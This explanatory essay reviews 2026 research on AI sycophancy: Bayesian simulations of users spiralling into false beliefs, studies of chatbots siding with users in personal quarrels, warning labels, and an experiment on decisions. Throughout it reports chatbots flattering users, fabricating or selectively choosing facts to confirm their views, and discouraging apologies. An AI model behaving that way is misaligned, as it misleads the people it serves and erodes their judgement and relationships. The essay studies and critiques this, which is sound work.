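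The default chatbot's similarity to the confirming one matters most for ordinary use, because most people never tell a chatbot how to pick its examples. Batista and Griffiths found the two statistically equivalent on both measures. For discovery, however, they counted any difference under 11.9 percentage points as equivalent, which is a wide margin when the rates are 5.9% and 8.4%. The data rule out a difference that large, but one discovery rate could still be double the other.

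More people dropped out of some conditions than others, which weakens the random assignment. If people who found contradictory sequences annoying left early, those who stayed may have been more patient or better at puzzles, and the discovery rate in their condition would look too high. The game was also short, and a few more rounds might have narrowed or widened the gaps between conditions. Wason's successful students tried eight sets on average before announcing a rule, and some of the others made several wrong announcements before finding the right one.

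### The player's share of the error

The experiment did not measure participants' confirmation bias, so it can't show whether that bias moderated the chatbot's effect. Habitual positive testers may have suffered most from the confirming chatbot, or everyone may have suffered equally, as the mathematics suggests. The evidence for a feedback loop is slightly stronger. The chatbot's examples depended on the player's guess, and removing that link in the random condition made a very large difference to confidence. A stricter test would show players the sets that the chatbot had chosen for someone else, which would keep the style of the examples and remove only the tailoring. There is also no sign that growing confidence affected the chatbot's choices. A player who kept the same guess could have received the same kind of example in the third round as in the first.

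People in the random condition, without a chatbot's help in defending their guess, gave it up. The 57-point fall is hard to reconcile with the idea that people cling to their first thought whatever the evidence, at least when the thought is about numbers. They struggled to find a better guess, and about 70% still hadn't worked out the rule by the end. People may well hold on to a first thought more firmly when discussing their marriage or their politics.

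The random condition can't show how players would have done by testing their own guesses, because the sequences didn't depend on what they typed. The experiment would have needed a group who proposed their own sets and were told only whether each one fit, as Wason's students were. Without that group, nobody can say how much the chatbot added to the ordinary human habit. It may have added something, because a player who guesses "increasing by two" and tries 1, 3, 5 would learn at once that the guess is wrong, since those numbers are odd. A chatbot that offers only sets fitting both the guess and the true rule will never produce 1, 3, 5, so it removes the one kind of positive test that would have shown the error.

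It is also unclear why GPT-5.1 behaved this way by default. It might have learned from human ratings that people like having their guesses confirmed, or it might have read a stated guess as a request for examples that fit it. It might also tend to choose confirming examples regardless of the user. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) had eleven language models play the guesser in a version of Wason's game, with many different rules and up to 45 turns. The models mostly proposed sets that fitted their own current guess, although there was no user to please. GPT-4o proposed about one set that conflicted with its guess for every four that fitted it, close to the ratio among Wason's unsuccessful students, and found the rule in 11% of games. Gemini 2.5 Pro tested its guesses more rigorously and found the rule in 73%.

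Instructions first developed for human players raised the average success rate from 42% to 56% among models that write out their reasoning before answering. One instruction was to build a set opposite to the last one in some respect, and another was to look for two rules at once, one for the sets that fit and one for the sets that don't. Jhaveri and colleagues did not test GPT-5.1, and a model may check its own guesses differently from how it answers a user's. But a chatbot that learned positive testing from human writing would confirm people's guesses even if nobody had ever rewarded it for agreeing, and changing the ratings alone might not stop it.

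## A model of a perfectly rational user and an agreeable chatbot

Batista and Griffiths's calculation implies that a chatbot can mislead people who have no bias, but it covers only users who suspect nothing. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates whole conversations, using no real people and no real chatbot. Some of the simulated users know that the chatbot may be flattering them. An ideal Bayesian is an imaginary person who updates their beliefs exactly according to Bayes' rule, with no confirmation bias, no wish to be right and no need for company. If such a person still becomes certain of something false, the harm can't depend on those human weaknesses.

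### One round of conversation

The simulated user is unsure about a single yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe. Each round has four steps. First, the user voices an opinion drawn at random in proportion to their current belief, so someone who is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous voices that view 70% of the time. Second, the chatbot privately collects a few relevant facts, such as the day's headlines. Third, it reports one of them, truthfully or not. Fourth, the user updates their belief by Bayes' rule and takes the new belief into the next round.

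The chatbot's replies are either impartial or sycophantic. An impartial reply truthfully reports one of the facts, picked at random. A sycophantic reply reports whatever will most strengthen the user's belief in the opinion they have just voiced, even if the chatbot has to make it up. The sycophancy rate, π, is the probability that a given reply is sycophantic. If the user voices the opposite opinion in the next round, the chatbot will support that one just as readily, because it doesn't favour either answer.

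In the simulations, vaccines are safe, and the user starts out 50% confident that they are. The chatbot collects two facts per round, each of which points to the truth with probability 3/5 and otherwise to the false view. Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each value of π from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1. They counted a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if the user ever reached 99% confidence in the false view. They chose these numbers arbitrarily, and found that a different starting belief or threshold changed the overall rates but not the pattern.

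A fact pointing to the false view is 1.5 times as likely to turn up if that view is right as if it is wrong (3/5 divided by 2/5). A trusting user therefore multiplies the odds of the false view by 1.5 after each such report, and divides them by 1.5 after each report pointing the other way. Confidence of 99% means odds of 99 to 1. Starting from even odds:

11 net reports: 1.5¹¹ ≈ 86, or 98.9% confidence

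12 net reports: 1.5¹² ≈ 130, or 99.2% confidence

So the user crosses the line once reports favouring the false view outnumber those favouring the truth by 12. With an impartial chatbot, reports favouring the truth pull ahead by one every five rounds on average, and only about 0.8% of users would cross the line, however long they kept talking.

### Agreement compared with random error

In the first set of simulations, the user believes that every reply is impartial. Spirals were significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot at every positive value of π, including 0.1. At π = 1, half of all users spiralled, because the facts no longer affect the outcome and the user is equally likely to end up believing the true view or the false one. Konigsberg (2026), in *The Sycophancy Externality*, reran the model with 50 rounds instead of 100 and found spirals in 44.5% of conversations at π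 = 0.8 and 50.6% at π = 1.

At π = 1, the model's arithmetic implies that about 74% of users end up certain of the view they voiced first. Chandra and colleagues attribute the outcome to that first opinion, but it doesn't decide the outcome on its own, because after one supportive reply the user is 60% sure and may well voice the other view next.

A sycophantic chatbot of this kind also makes things up, so fabrication alone might explain why users are misled. To test this, the researchers simulated a second chatbot that fabricates just as often but at random, regardless of what the user has said. It also caused spirals, but fewer at every positive value of π. If every reply is random, about 23% of users should cross the threshold within 100 rounds, compared with half when every reply is sycophantic.

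Making the chatbot's replies independent of the user's messages breaks the feedback loop and removes much of the harm. But the researchers wrote the rules for both sides of this simulation, so the result shows that a loop can cause this harm, not how often it does so elsewhere. Chandra and colleagues cite measured sycophancy rates of 50% to 70% in leading chatbots as a rough guide to π. But π is the chance that a reply is designed to be as confirming as possible, which is a stricter standard than agreement on a benchmark.

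### A chatbot that only reports true facts

One obvious remedy is to stop the chatbot from making things up. Chandra and colleagues modelled a chatbot that reports only true facts but, when sycophantic, chooses the one that best supports the user's view. They compare it to a product that looks up and cites its sources but is still trained to please users.

When a user states the false view, this chatbot can report a supporting fact unless both of its facts point to the truth. It therefore reports one 64% of the time (1 − 0.6 × 0.6), compared with 40% for an impartial chatbot. When the user states the true view, it reports a fact favouring the false view only if both of its facts favour that view, which happens 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4).

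For a user at 50%, these two figures average out to 40%, exactly as with an impartial chatbot. The trouble begins when bad luck moves the user. If *b* is the user's belief in the false view and every reply is sycophantic, then:

chance that the next report favours the false view = 0.64*b* + 0.16(1 − *b*)

This passes one half when *b* is about 71%. Three misleading reports in a row raise a new user's *b* to 77%, and from there the chatbot's true statements move them further from the truth, on average. If conversations had no time limit, about 15% of users would reach 99% confidence in the false view.

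In the simulations, truthfulness reduced spirals considerably, but when π was 0.1 or higher they were still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot. Some of these spirals would be temporary, since the count includes anyone who crosses the threshold even once. When fewer than about four in ten replies are sycophantic, a truthful chatbot's reports favour the truth on average, even for a user who is sure of the false view, so further conversation tends to move that user back towards the truth.

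### A user who has been warned

Another remedy is to warn people. The warned user in the model knows exactly how sycophantic and impartial replies work, but not how often this chatbot gives each. They start by treating every value of π as equally likely. Each reply then changes their beliefs about both the chatbot and vaccines.

Agreement counts for less if the user knows that half the replies are sycophantic and that the chatbot may fabricate. The chatbot will agree 80% of the time if the user's stated view is right (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6) and 70% of the time if it is wrong (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4). Each agreeing reply should therefore multiply the odds that the view is right by only 1.14, and the user would need 35 in a row, instead of 12, to get from 50% to 99% confidence. A contradicting reply still shifts the odds by the full factor of 1.5, because only impartial replies contradict the user.

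Forewarned users spiralled far less often. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, the chart of their rates stops at 1.5%, while the chart for trusting users runs to 60%. Their rates were still significantly above the impartial baseline for π between 0.1 and 0.5, then declined from 0.6 upwards. A chatbot that is rarely sycophantic has few chances to mislead the user. One that is nearly always sycophantic changes sides whenever the user does, so the user soon notices and stops learning from it, and their belief stays near 50%. In between, the chatbot gives enough impartial replies for the user to trust it somewhat, and enough sycophantic ones to mislead them.

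Combining the remedies did not remove the risk either. Forewarned users with a truthful chatbot spiralled significantly more often than the baseline from π = 0.2 upwards, and more often than forewarned users whose chatbot could fabricate. Chandra and colleagues suspect that people find selective truth harder to detect than invention. Another reason is that true facts remain informative even when the chatbot picks them to please the user. If every reply is sycophantic and the user knows it, agreement from the truthful chatbot still multiplies the odds that the user's view is correct by 1.31 (0.84 / 0.64), while agreement from the fabricating one leaves them unchanged. Only the truthful chatbot can therefore make such users confident, and most of the users it makes confident will be right.

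The researchers compare the forewarned user's position to Bayesian persuasion, a result the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow published in 2011. In their example, a prosecutor can raise the conviction rate even though the judge knows exactly how the prosecutor works. Suppose 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts whenever guilt is at least 50% likely. The prosecutor chooses an investigation that incriminates all the guilty and three-sevenths of the innocent. It incriminates 60% of defendants, half of whom are guilty, so the judge convicts all 60%. The judge's average belief in guilt is still 30%, just as average belief did not change in Batista and Griffiths's calculation, but more cases now reach the 50% threshold for conviction.

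The same example shows why forewarned users do so well. A judge who convicted only at 99% certainty would convict at most 30.3% of defendants (0.30 / 0.99), whatever investigation the prosecutor designed. Similarly, a user who starts at 50% and weighs every reply correctly has at most about a 1% chance of ever becoming 99% sure of the false view, averaged over the sycophancy rates the user considered possible. Careful people who are 99% sure are sometimes wrong, and most of the remaining errors among forewarned users are of this ordinary kind. "Delusional spiral" seems too strong a term for them. Chandra and colleagues reply that even a tiny increase matters when a billion people use chatbots. That is true, but the relevant number is the increase over an impartial chatbot, which is smaller than the total error rate.

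Konigsberg adds a friend who talks to the user for 10 rounds afterwards and takes everything the user reports at face value. At π = 0.8, the friend's belief in the truth was on average 9.8 points lower than if the user had talked to an impartial chatbot. When the user was forewarned, it was still 9.4 points lower, although fewer than 0.2% of forewarned users had spiralled. Konigsberg concludes that vigilance protects users but not the people around them, because moderate views arouse less suspicion than extreme ones.

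However, the simulated friend never suspects anyone, so the simulation can't support that explanation. The measure also treats a friend who learned nothing the same as one who learned something false. Forewarned users who recognise that a chatbot is very sycophantic stay near 50% and have little to pass on, which could account for much of the 9.4 points.

### Is misplaced trust a bias?

The trusting user has no confirmation bias but holds a false belief about the chatbot. The users in Batista and Griffiths's *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) also hold a false belief about the chatbot, which is that its examples are a fair sample of the world.

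A user could reasonably assume at the start that the chatbot is impartial, as people do with an encyclopedia. That assumption is much harder to defend after 50 rounds in which the chatbot has supported whatever the user said, even when the user changed sides. A sensible person would begin to suspect sycophancy, but the model gives the trusting user no way to consider that possibility. The trusting user is therefore not ideal in the everyday sense, because they can never discover that a source is biased.

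This one assumption accounts for nearly all the harm at high sycophancy. In Konigsberg's simulations at π = 0.8, 44.5% of trusting users spiralled, compared with fewer than 0.2% of forewarned users. With an impartial chatbot, hardly anyone in either group should spiral. Sycophancy and misplaced trust therefore do far more damage together than the sum of their separate effects. If real people showed this pattern, it would count as moderation.

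Whether misplaced trust counts as a human bias depends on its source. It may be plain ignorance, which a warning could cure. But Glickman and Sharot's participants gave more weight to answers they believed came from an AI, and a general habit of deferring to machines would be harder to change. Chandra and colleagues also cite studies in which some people noticed the flattery and became sceptical, while others noticed it and accepted it as valid or even welcomed it. The forewarned user in the model never accepts flattery after noticing it. Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, whose spirals the press reported, both came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them but carried on.

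### Adding a human habit to the model

The simulated user also behaves oddly by voicing an opinion at random each round. A person who is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous would probably keep raising that worry rather than argue the other side three times in ten. This matters because a sycophantic chatbot supplies evidence for the true view every time the user voices it.

Suppose instead that the user always voices whichever view they currently think is more likely. This is close to positive testing, and a user who thinks the chatbot is impartial would see no harm in it. Chandra and colleagues did not simulate this habit, but its effect can be calculated from their settings. The figures below are the chances that a trusting user reaches 99% confidence in the false view, with no limit on the number of rounds.

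| How the user picks an opinion to voice | Impartial chatbot | Truthful chatbot, always sycophantic |
|---|---|---|
| At random, in proportion to belief | 0.8% | 15.1% |
| Always the likelier view | 0.8% | 26.5% |

The habit does no harm with an impartial chatbot, whose responses don't depend on what the user says. With the sycophantic chatbot, it adds 11.4 points, all from the interaction term (26.5 − 15.1 − 0.8 + 0.8). In this model, a chatbot can mislead a user who has no bias in how they seek evidence, and a common habit makes the outcome considerably worse.

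Facts from other sources, which nobody has selected for the user, would help. Once the user is nearly sure of the false view, they would need about 1.4 of these facts per chatbot reply to offset the truthful sycophant's influence, and five if the chatbot can fabricate facts without restriction. Someone who reads the news and talks to sceptical people might manage the lower number, but few people check five independent facts for every message they read.

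Chandra and colleagues treat the ideal Bayesian as the best anyone could do at resisting misleading reports, so if an ideal reasoner is vulnerable, ordinary people must be too. This reasoning fails for the trusting user, whose perfect updating helps the chatbot mislead them. Ordinary stubbornness and inattention protect people here, even though Bayes' rule counts them as failings. Someone who gives each report half its proper weight needs 23 net misleading reports to become 99% sure of the false claim, instead of 12. Someone who gets bored after 10 messages can't reach 99%, and someone who starts out 95% sure that vaccines are safe needs 19 reports.

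Real users may be worse off in ways the model leaves out. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) objects that accounts based on sycophancy focus mainly on the beliefs a chatbot confirms or entrenches. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that people in these episodes may also spend excessive time with the chatbot and withdraw from others, which their model doesn't cover.

### A user who enjoys flattery

A later model builds human weakness in from the start. Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, describe the user's belief with a single number, *H*, the logarithm of the odds of the false view. It is zero at 50% and positive when the user leans towards the false view. For a user with no prior leaning, it changes over time as follows:

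dH/dt = aH − 2r sinh(H), where a = echo × flattery

"Echo" is how strongly the chatbot mirrors the user, and "flattery" is how much the user loves being flattered. The first term pushes belief away from 50%. The second, scaled by *r*, pulls it back and grows steeply as the user becomes more certain. Near 50%, sinh(*H*) is close to *H*, so the push is stronger only if *a* is greater than 2*r*. Below that threshold, the user's belief returns to 50%. At twice the threshold, it settles at about 90% in one view or the other. A user who already leans towards the false view is more likely to settle on it.

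Ghosh and colleagues multiply the chatbot's sycophancy by the user's susceptibility to flattery, so in their model a sycophantic chatbot can't harm a user who is indifferent to flattery. This is an assumption, and they had no data from real people to check it against. Their "flattery" number also stands for two different things, enjoying agreement and failing to notice that it is insincere. The trusting user in Chandra and colleagues' model takes no pleasure in agreement and still spirals, so failing to notice insincerity can be enough on its own.

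Ghosh and colleagues find that strong, authentic outside evidence can reverse a settled false belief, unless the chatbot selects that evidence as well. They also propose that users could detect sycophancy by starting several separate conversations while still undecided, leaning slightly one way or the other in each, and checking whether the chatbot's evidence changes to match. This requires users to argue for a view they may not favour, which someone who always voices the view they think more likely will never do.

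## Advice on quarrels that tells people they were right

Players in the number game had little reason to care which rule was correct, and the simulated user had no wishes. People in a quarrel generally want to have been right, because otherwise they may owe someone an apology and have to think less of themselves. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites research suggesting that people value seeing themselves as generous and moral for its own sake. This makes them likely to seek conversations that support that view.

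People also describe a quarrel from their own side, often without meaning to mislead. They know their own intentions but can only guess the other person's, and they may leave out awkward details, as the woman with the flatmate left out the electricity bill. A chatbot has only this account. If it accepts the account and adds reasons, it supplies the justification that people look for in motivated reasoning.

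### How often chatbots take the user's side

Cheng and colleagues studied what they call social sycophancy, in which a chatbot affirms the user's actions or self-image, not just their factual claims. If someone writes "I think I did something wrong" and the chatbot replies that they did what was right for them, it flatters the user while contradicting what they said.

Researchers tested 11 models in 2025, including GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash. According to their summary, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, a figure that refers to percentage points. On 3,027 requests for personal advice, advice columnists and top-rated online commenters affirmed the action in 39% of the replies that took a clear position. The models averaged 87%, more than twice the human rate.

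Cheng and colleagues left out replies that took no clear position, which were the majority. Based on counts in the preprint of the same title by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), the models affirmed the action in about 25% of all replies and criticised it in 3%, while people affirmed it in 12% and criticised it in 19%. The gap therefore comes at least as much from how rarely chatbots criticise the action as from how often they affirm it.

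The researchers also used 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts where the top comment blamed the writer, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. One writer had left bags of rubbish on a tree branch because the park had no bins. The top comment pointed out that visitors to such a park are supposed to take their rubbish home, but GPT-4o praised the writer's intention to clean up. The Reddit commenters also had only the writer's account, so a one-sided story can't fully explain the models' leniency.

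The 51% is hard to interpret because the models could give only a verdict, and random guessing would also have cleared about half of the writers. When the models could answer freely, they endorsed the writer's action in 56% of clear replies. Including posts where the community had sided with the writer would have shown whether the models were lenient or just bad at telling the cases apart.

The last test used 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document. On average, the models endorsed the action in 47% of clear replies, from 22% for Qwen to 71% for DeepSeek. This test had no human responses for comparison.

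In a July 2026 letter to *Science*, quoted in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026), Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University objected that the highly rated comments and expert answers used as human comparisons may not reflect ordinary social life, where people flatter each other too. Cheng and colleagues replied in the same exchange, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, that they had chosen people with no stake in the dispute because users often see chatbots as neutral outsiders. Their findings also held when they compared chatbots with online crowdworkers. They accept that no single human baseline is ideal, and that close friends might differ from chatbots either more or less than strangers do.

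### What agreement did to people

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined they had written one of four Reddit posts. In one post, the writer announces a pregnancy at a family Christmas, three weeks after a sister-in-law's miscarriage. In another, a wealthy relative gives a cousin's teenage daughter a Cartier ring and a designer bag, which upsets the girl's mother. Reddit commenters had blamed all four writers, but GPT-4o's responses had cleared them.

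Each participant read one reply, which either took the writer's side or explained why the writer was in the wrong. They then wrote a message to the other person in the dispute, and rated how right they thought they were and how willing they were to repair the relationship by apologising, doing something to make things better or changing something about themselves.

In the third experiment, 800 participants recalled a real conflict of their own, such as leaving a sibling out of a party, and discussed it over eight turns with one of two versions of GPT-4o. One version was instructed to treat the participant's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as unreasonable, unjustified and morally unacceptable. Both were told to be polite and empathic, and not to suggest any action, such as an apology, unless the user asked about it.

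The table gives the difference between the agreeing and disagreeing replies, in points on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or impersonal reply | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined conflict, with a reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

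All six differences are statistically clear. The messages participants wrote showed the same pattern, with 75% of those who had read a disagreeing reply apologising or admitting fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an agreeing one. These results cover intentions and draft messages, and the study did not follow participants to see whether they apologised. Participants also trusted the agreeing chatbot more and were more willing to use it again.

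The live chat experiment can't show whether a feedback loop occurred, because the researchers fixed the chatbot's stance for the whole conversation and asked participants how right they felt only at the end. A single reply produced larger differences in the other two experiments, so the effect does not depend on a loop.

### Leaving out the other person

Cheng and colleagues suggest that agreeing replies work by keeping users focused on themselves. In the live chats, the agreeing chatbot mentioned the other person less often than the disagreeing one, and fewer than 10% of its messages raised how that person might see things. Earlier research found that people focused on themselves are less inclined to make amends.

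This analysis was exploratory and does not establish the cause. A chatbot explaining why someone was wrong will almost inevitably mention the person they wronged, so the absence of that person's perspective may be only a by-product of agreeing with the user. Participants may simply have accepted the chatbot's verdict. An experiment could separate these explanations by using a chatbot that takes the user's side but also describes how the other person may have felt.

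A warm tone does not seem to explain the effect. In the first experiment, some replies of each kind sounded like a close friend, opening with "Hey there", while others were impersonal. Tone made no reliable difference to how right people felt, how willing they were to make amends, or how much agreement affected them. For feeling in the right, the interaction between tone and agreement was −0.07 points (95% confidence interval −0.51 to 0.38), which rules out a large contribution from tone but not a modest one.

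This result supports treating sycophancy separately from companionship-reinforcing behaviour, at least for judgements about a quarrel. But one friendly message is a weak form of companionship, and months of affectionate conversation might have a different effect.

Participants rated advice more highly when they thought a person had written it, but replies that agreed with them affected their judgement about equally whether labelled as human or AI. Glickman and Sharot's participants, by contrast, gave more weight to answers labelled as AI.

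### Does the user's bias matter?

Cheng and colleagues tested whether the effects of agreement depended on participants' age, gender, ethnicity, personality, attitudes towards AI or experience of using it. In the first experiment, agreement increased people's sense of being right more if they had positive attitudes towards AI, but this difference did not appear in the live chat. No other trait reliably changed the effect on people's sense of being right or their willingness to repair the relationship.

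In the second experiment, the effect was stronger among participants who thought the adviser was objective. But participants could judge the adviser's objectivity only after reading its reply, and being persuaded by the reply might have led them to call the adviser objective. The judgement could therefore be a result of the adviser's influence rather than a cause of it.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that almost anyone can be susceptible, not just people who are already vulnerable. That is a reasonable reading, though experiments with about 800 people can easily miss modest differences between groups. Human bias may still play a part. If nearly everyone wants to have been in the right, comparing people will reveal little about what that wish contributes, just as comparing house fires would not reveal that fire needs oxygen, because every house contains air. The researchers also measured general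 traits, not how strongly each person wanted to be right about the quarrel.

A better test would give some people advice on their own quarrel and others advice on a stranger's. The experiments allow a rough version of this comparison, and it does not support the idea that wanting to be right strengthens the chatbot's influence. The chatbot's agreement made about twice as much difference in the first experiment, where participants stood in for a stranger, as in the live chat, where the quarrel was their own. Much of the effect may therefore come from people treating the reply as an informed second opinion, which requires no particular bias.

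The experiments differ in too many other ways to settle the matter. People had probably made up their minds about their own quarrels long before the chat, and the researchers had asked for ambiguous quarrels. The wish to be right may also have worked mainly by making people resist criticism. After eight turns with a chatbot that took the other side, participants still rated how right they were, on average, just above the scale's midpoint of 4.

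### Agreement or disagreement?

Every figure in the table compares a chatbot that agreed with one that disagreed. In the live chat, people's average rating of themselves was just above 5 when the chatbot agreed and just above 4 when it disagreed. The experiment had no group without a chatbot and took no ratings before the conversation, so it can't show whether agreement raised the ratings, disagreement lowered them, or both. If people would have rated themselves at 5 without a chatbot, disagreement caused nearly all of the difference, and if they would have rated themselves at 4, agreement did.

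The comparison is still relevant to chatbot design because GPT-4o and GPT-5, when Cheng and colleagues gave them the same conversations without any instruction to agree, both endorsed users' actions at rates much closer to the agreeing version's than to the disagreeing one's. People who talk to a default chatbot may therefore come away less willing to apologise than if it had argued against them. It is unknown whether they end up less willing than if they had not used a chatbot at all. More apologies might not always be better, since some participants may have been right about their ambiguous conflicts.

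Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison, explaining that people often took "neutral" replies as approval. Such a comparison may still be possible. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, Yu and Rau (2026) prepared replies to conflicts at five levels, from critical through neutral to gushing. About 1,000 participants rated how sycophantic the replies were, and their ratings followed the intended order. Trust was highest towards the middle of the range, but Yu and Rau did not measure willingness to apologise.

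One follow-up did compare an agreeable chatbot with a neutral one. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) mainly reports a longer trial, but it also describes a single-conversation study of conflict scenarios with 1,099 people. The researchers suspected that the agreeable chatbot might leave users with a worse opinion of the other person in the conflict. It did not increase blame of that person compared with the neutral chatbot, or make users less likely to consider that person's perspective.

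The neutral chatbot in this research was GPT-4o with no instruction to take a side, and a second pass removed any validating language from its replies. It differed much less from the agreeable chatbot than Cheng and colleagues' disagreeing chatbot did, so finding no increase in blame suggests that some of their effect came from the disagreeing chatbot. The result on perspective-taking also counts against their proposed explanation. But the two studies measured different things. Someone can feel more justified in leaving a sibling out of a party without thinking any worse of the sibling, so an agreeable chatbot might still make people less willing to apologise than a neutral one.

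### A warning above the chat

In the model by Chandra and colleagues, users who knew about sycophancy were much harder to mislead. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues tested warnings on 2,610 people in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026). They used the same agreeing chatbot and the same kind of live chat about a real conflict. One group saw no label, while others saw one of three banners. The first identified the chatbot as AI, the second added that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, and the third also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being.

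The two explicit warnings slightly reduced trust in the chatbot, but did not reliably make people feel less in the right or more willing to repair the conflict. They reduced people's sense of being in the right by an estimated 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, with confidence intervals reaching 0.19 and 0.20. A small benefit remains possible, because both intervals include 0.15, which the researchers had decided beforehand was the smallest effect worth detecting.

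One proposed explanation is that flattery works by making people feel understood, and the warnings didn't change that feeling. People may also accept that a chatbot flatters others but doubt that it is flattering them. The model of a warned user includes neither effect.

The missing comparison also limits this study. Every participant talked to the agreeing chatbot, so the study can't show how much that chatbot changed their minds. If most of the original effect came from the chatbot that disagreed, the agreeing one had little influence for the warnings to remove.

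## Thirty decisions in which chatbot advice made choices less extreme

Unlike the experiments on quarrels, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) included a group without a chatbot. People who spent a few minutes with an ordinary, fairly sycophantic chatbot made less extreme choices than people in that group. This is the strongest result so far against the idea that agreeable chatbots amplify whatever people already think.

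### Leaning, chatting, deciding

In March 2026, 1,510 American adults each made 10 of 30 decisions. Conlon and Schwardmann took the 30 from an earlier study, so they could not pick decisions that suited a hypothesis. For example, participants split $1,000 between a savings account and a stock fund, worked out a tax bill, decided how much of $3 to give a stranger, or said what they would pay for two bags of coffee. Most of the decisions involved real money.

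After reading about a decision, participants pressed one of two buttons to show which way they were leaning, such as "send little or nothing" or "send a substantial amount". They then either decided straight away or first talked for two and a half to four minutes to a chatbot running on GPT-4o or the newer GPT-5.2.

One version was told only to be friendly and brief, which makes it close to a default chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann gave the same opening messages to 54 other models, and about two-thirds of those models were less sycophantic than this version. The second version was also told to help people "feel confident in the way they're leaning". Every participant made some decisions with each version and some with neither.

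In one task, three strangers each secretly decide how much of $3 to put into a shared fund, which grows by a fifth before they split it equally. Two participants who were leaning towards giving little sent the same opening message. One was talking to the default chatbot, which answered that holding back was tempting but that the fund would shrink if everyone thought that way. This participant gave $1.61. The other also told the more sycophantic chatbot that they had found people ungenerous before. It replied that this experience was a valuable guide, and the participant gave nothing.

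### Sycophantic replies, milder choices

To measure sycophancy, the researchers listed 201 arguments for and against the options and had another model, Claude Sonnet 4, record which ones came up in each conversation. The default chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's leaning. On average, 62% of its arguments supported the leaning and 38% opposed it. In each of the 30 tasks, it also agreed with users and flattered them on average.

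Anyone who simply counted these arguments would have moved further in the direction they were already leaning. Conlon and Schwardmann call this polarisation, and measure it as the gap between the average choices of people who leaned up (towards giving more, say) and people who leaned down. The default chatbot lowered the choices of the first group by 0.113 standard deviations and raised those of the second by 0.103:

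change in the gap = −0.113 − 0.103 = −0.216

Without a chatbot the gap was 1.03 standard deviations, so the conversation closed about a fifth of it.

The gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 tasks, and in 10 of these the change was statistically reliable by a lenient standard (p < .10). The only reliable widening was in the coffee task. Across 30 tasks, that standard would produce one or two false positives in each direction by chance, which could explain the coffee result but not the ten narrowings.

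The figure of 0.22 probably overstates the chatbot's effect a little. Three tasks offered only two options, and someone who leans towards "yes" can waver only towards "no", so even random indecision brings the two groups closer together. When the researchers replaced these three choices with ratings of how sure people were, the gap still clearly narrowed, by 0.13 standard deviations.

With the more sycophantic chatbot, 77% of the arguments supported the user's leaning, and nearly all of the narrowing disappeared. The remaining change, −0.03, was indistinguishable from zero. So sycophancy affected participants' choices, but even at this high level it did not push those choices further apart than having no chat. With the extra instruction, GPT-4o still narrowed the gap somewhat, but GPT-5.2 did not.

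Few experts predicted this result. Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 experts in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields. Most (84.7%) correctly expected the chatbot to be sycophantic, and 82.3% predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would polarise choices. Only six predicted both that choices would converge and that sycophancy would work against this. Most of the others who expected convergence thought that sycophancy would backfire.

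### Information against flattery

Conlon and Schwardmann argue that choices became less extreme because the chatbot told people useful things they had overlooked, and that this outweighed its bias towards the option they already favoured. Someone who leans towards the stock fund has probably thought of its higher returns, so another argument about returns adds little, while a remark about a bad year may be new to them. The confirming chatbot in the number-rule game of *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* gave people no such new information.

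The best evidence for this explanation comes from the seven tasks with a correct answer, such as the tax bill. People who had talked to the default chatbot made errors 0.12 standard deviations smaller than people who had not. Backfiring flattery doesn't fit the results well, because more flattery should then have narrowed the gap further, and it did the opposite. Extra thinking time doesn't fit well either, because the gap didn't narrow more in tasks where people took longer.

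Still, the experiment compares chatbot advice with no advice, and an impartial adviser might have helped more. Raising the share of supporting arguments from 62% to 77% reduced the narrowing by about 0.18 standard deviations. If the same rate holds in the other direction, which nobody has tested, a chatbot that split its arguments evenly would have narrowed the gap by roughly another 0.14 standard deviations. On that estimate, the default chatbot's sycophancy did some harm, but the benefit of its information outweighed it.

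Narrowing is also not obviously good in the other 23 tasks. If a generous person gives a stranger less after a chat and a stingy person gives more, their choices become more alike, but neither original choice was wrong.

### People also became surer

Participants rated how certain they were that their choice was best for them. Conlon and Schwardmann treat the rise in certainty as a sign that people found the chatbot informative. The more sycophantic version makes this interpretation hard to accept as it stands. All figures in the table are in standard deviations and compare each chatbot with no chat.

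| | Default chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between choices | −0.22 | −0.03 (no reliable change) |
| Size of errors, tasks with a correct answer | −0.12 | −0.04 (no reliable change) |
| Certainty, tasks with a correct answer | +0.14 | +0.17 |
| Certainty, other tasks | +0.12 | +0.19 |
| Gap in confidence about which direction is right | −0.05 (no reliable change) | +0.12 |

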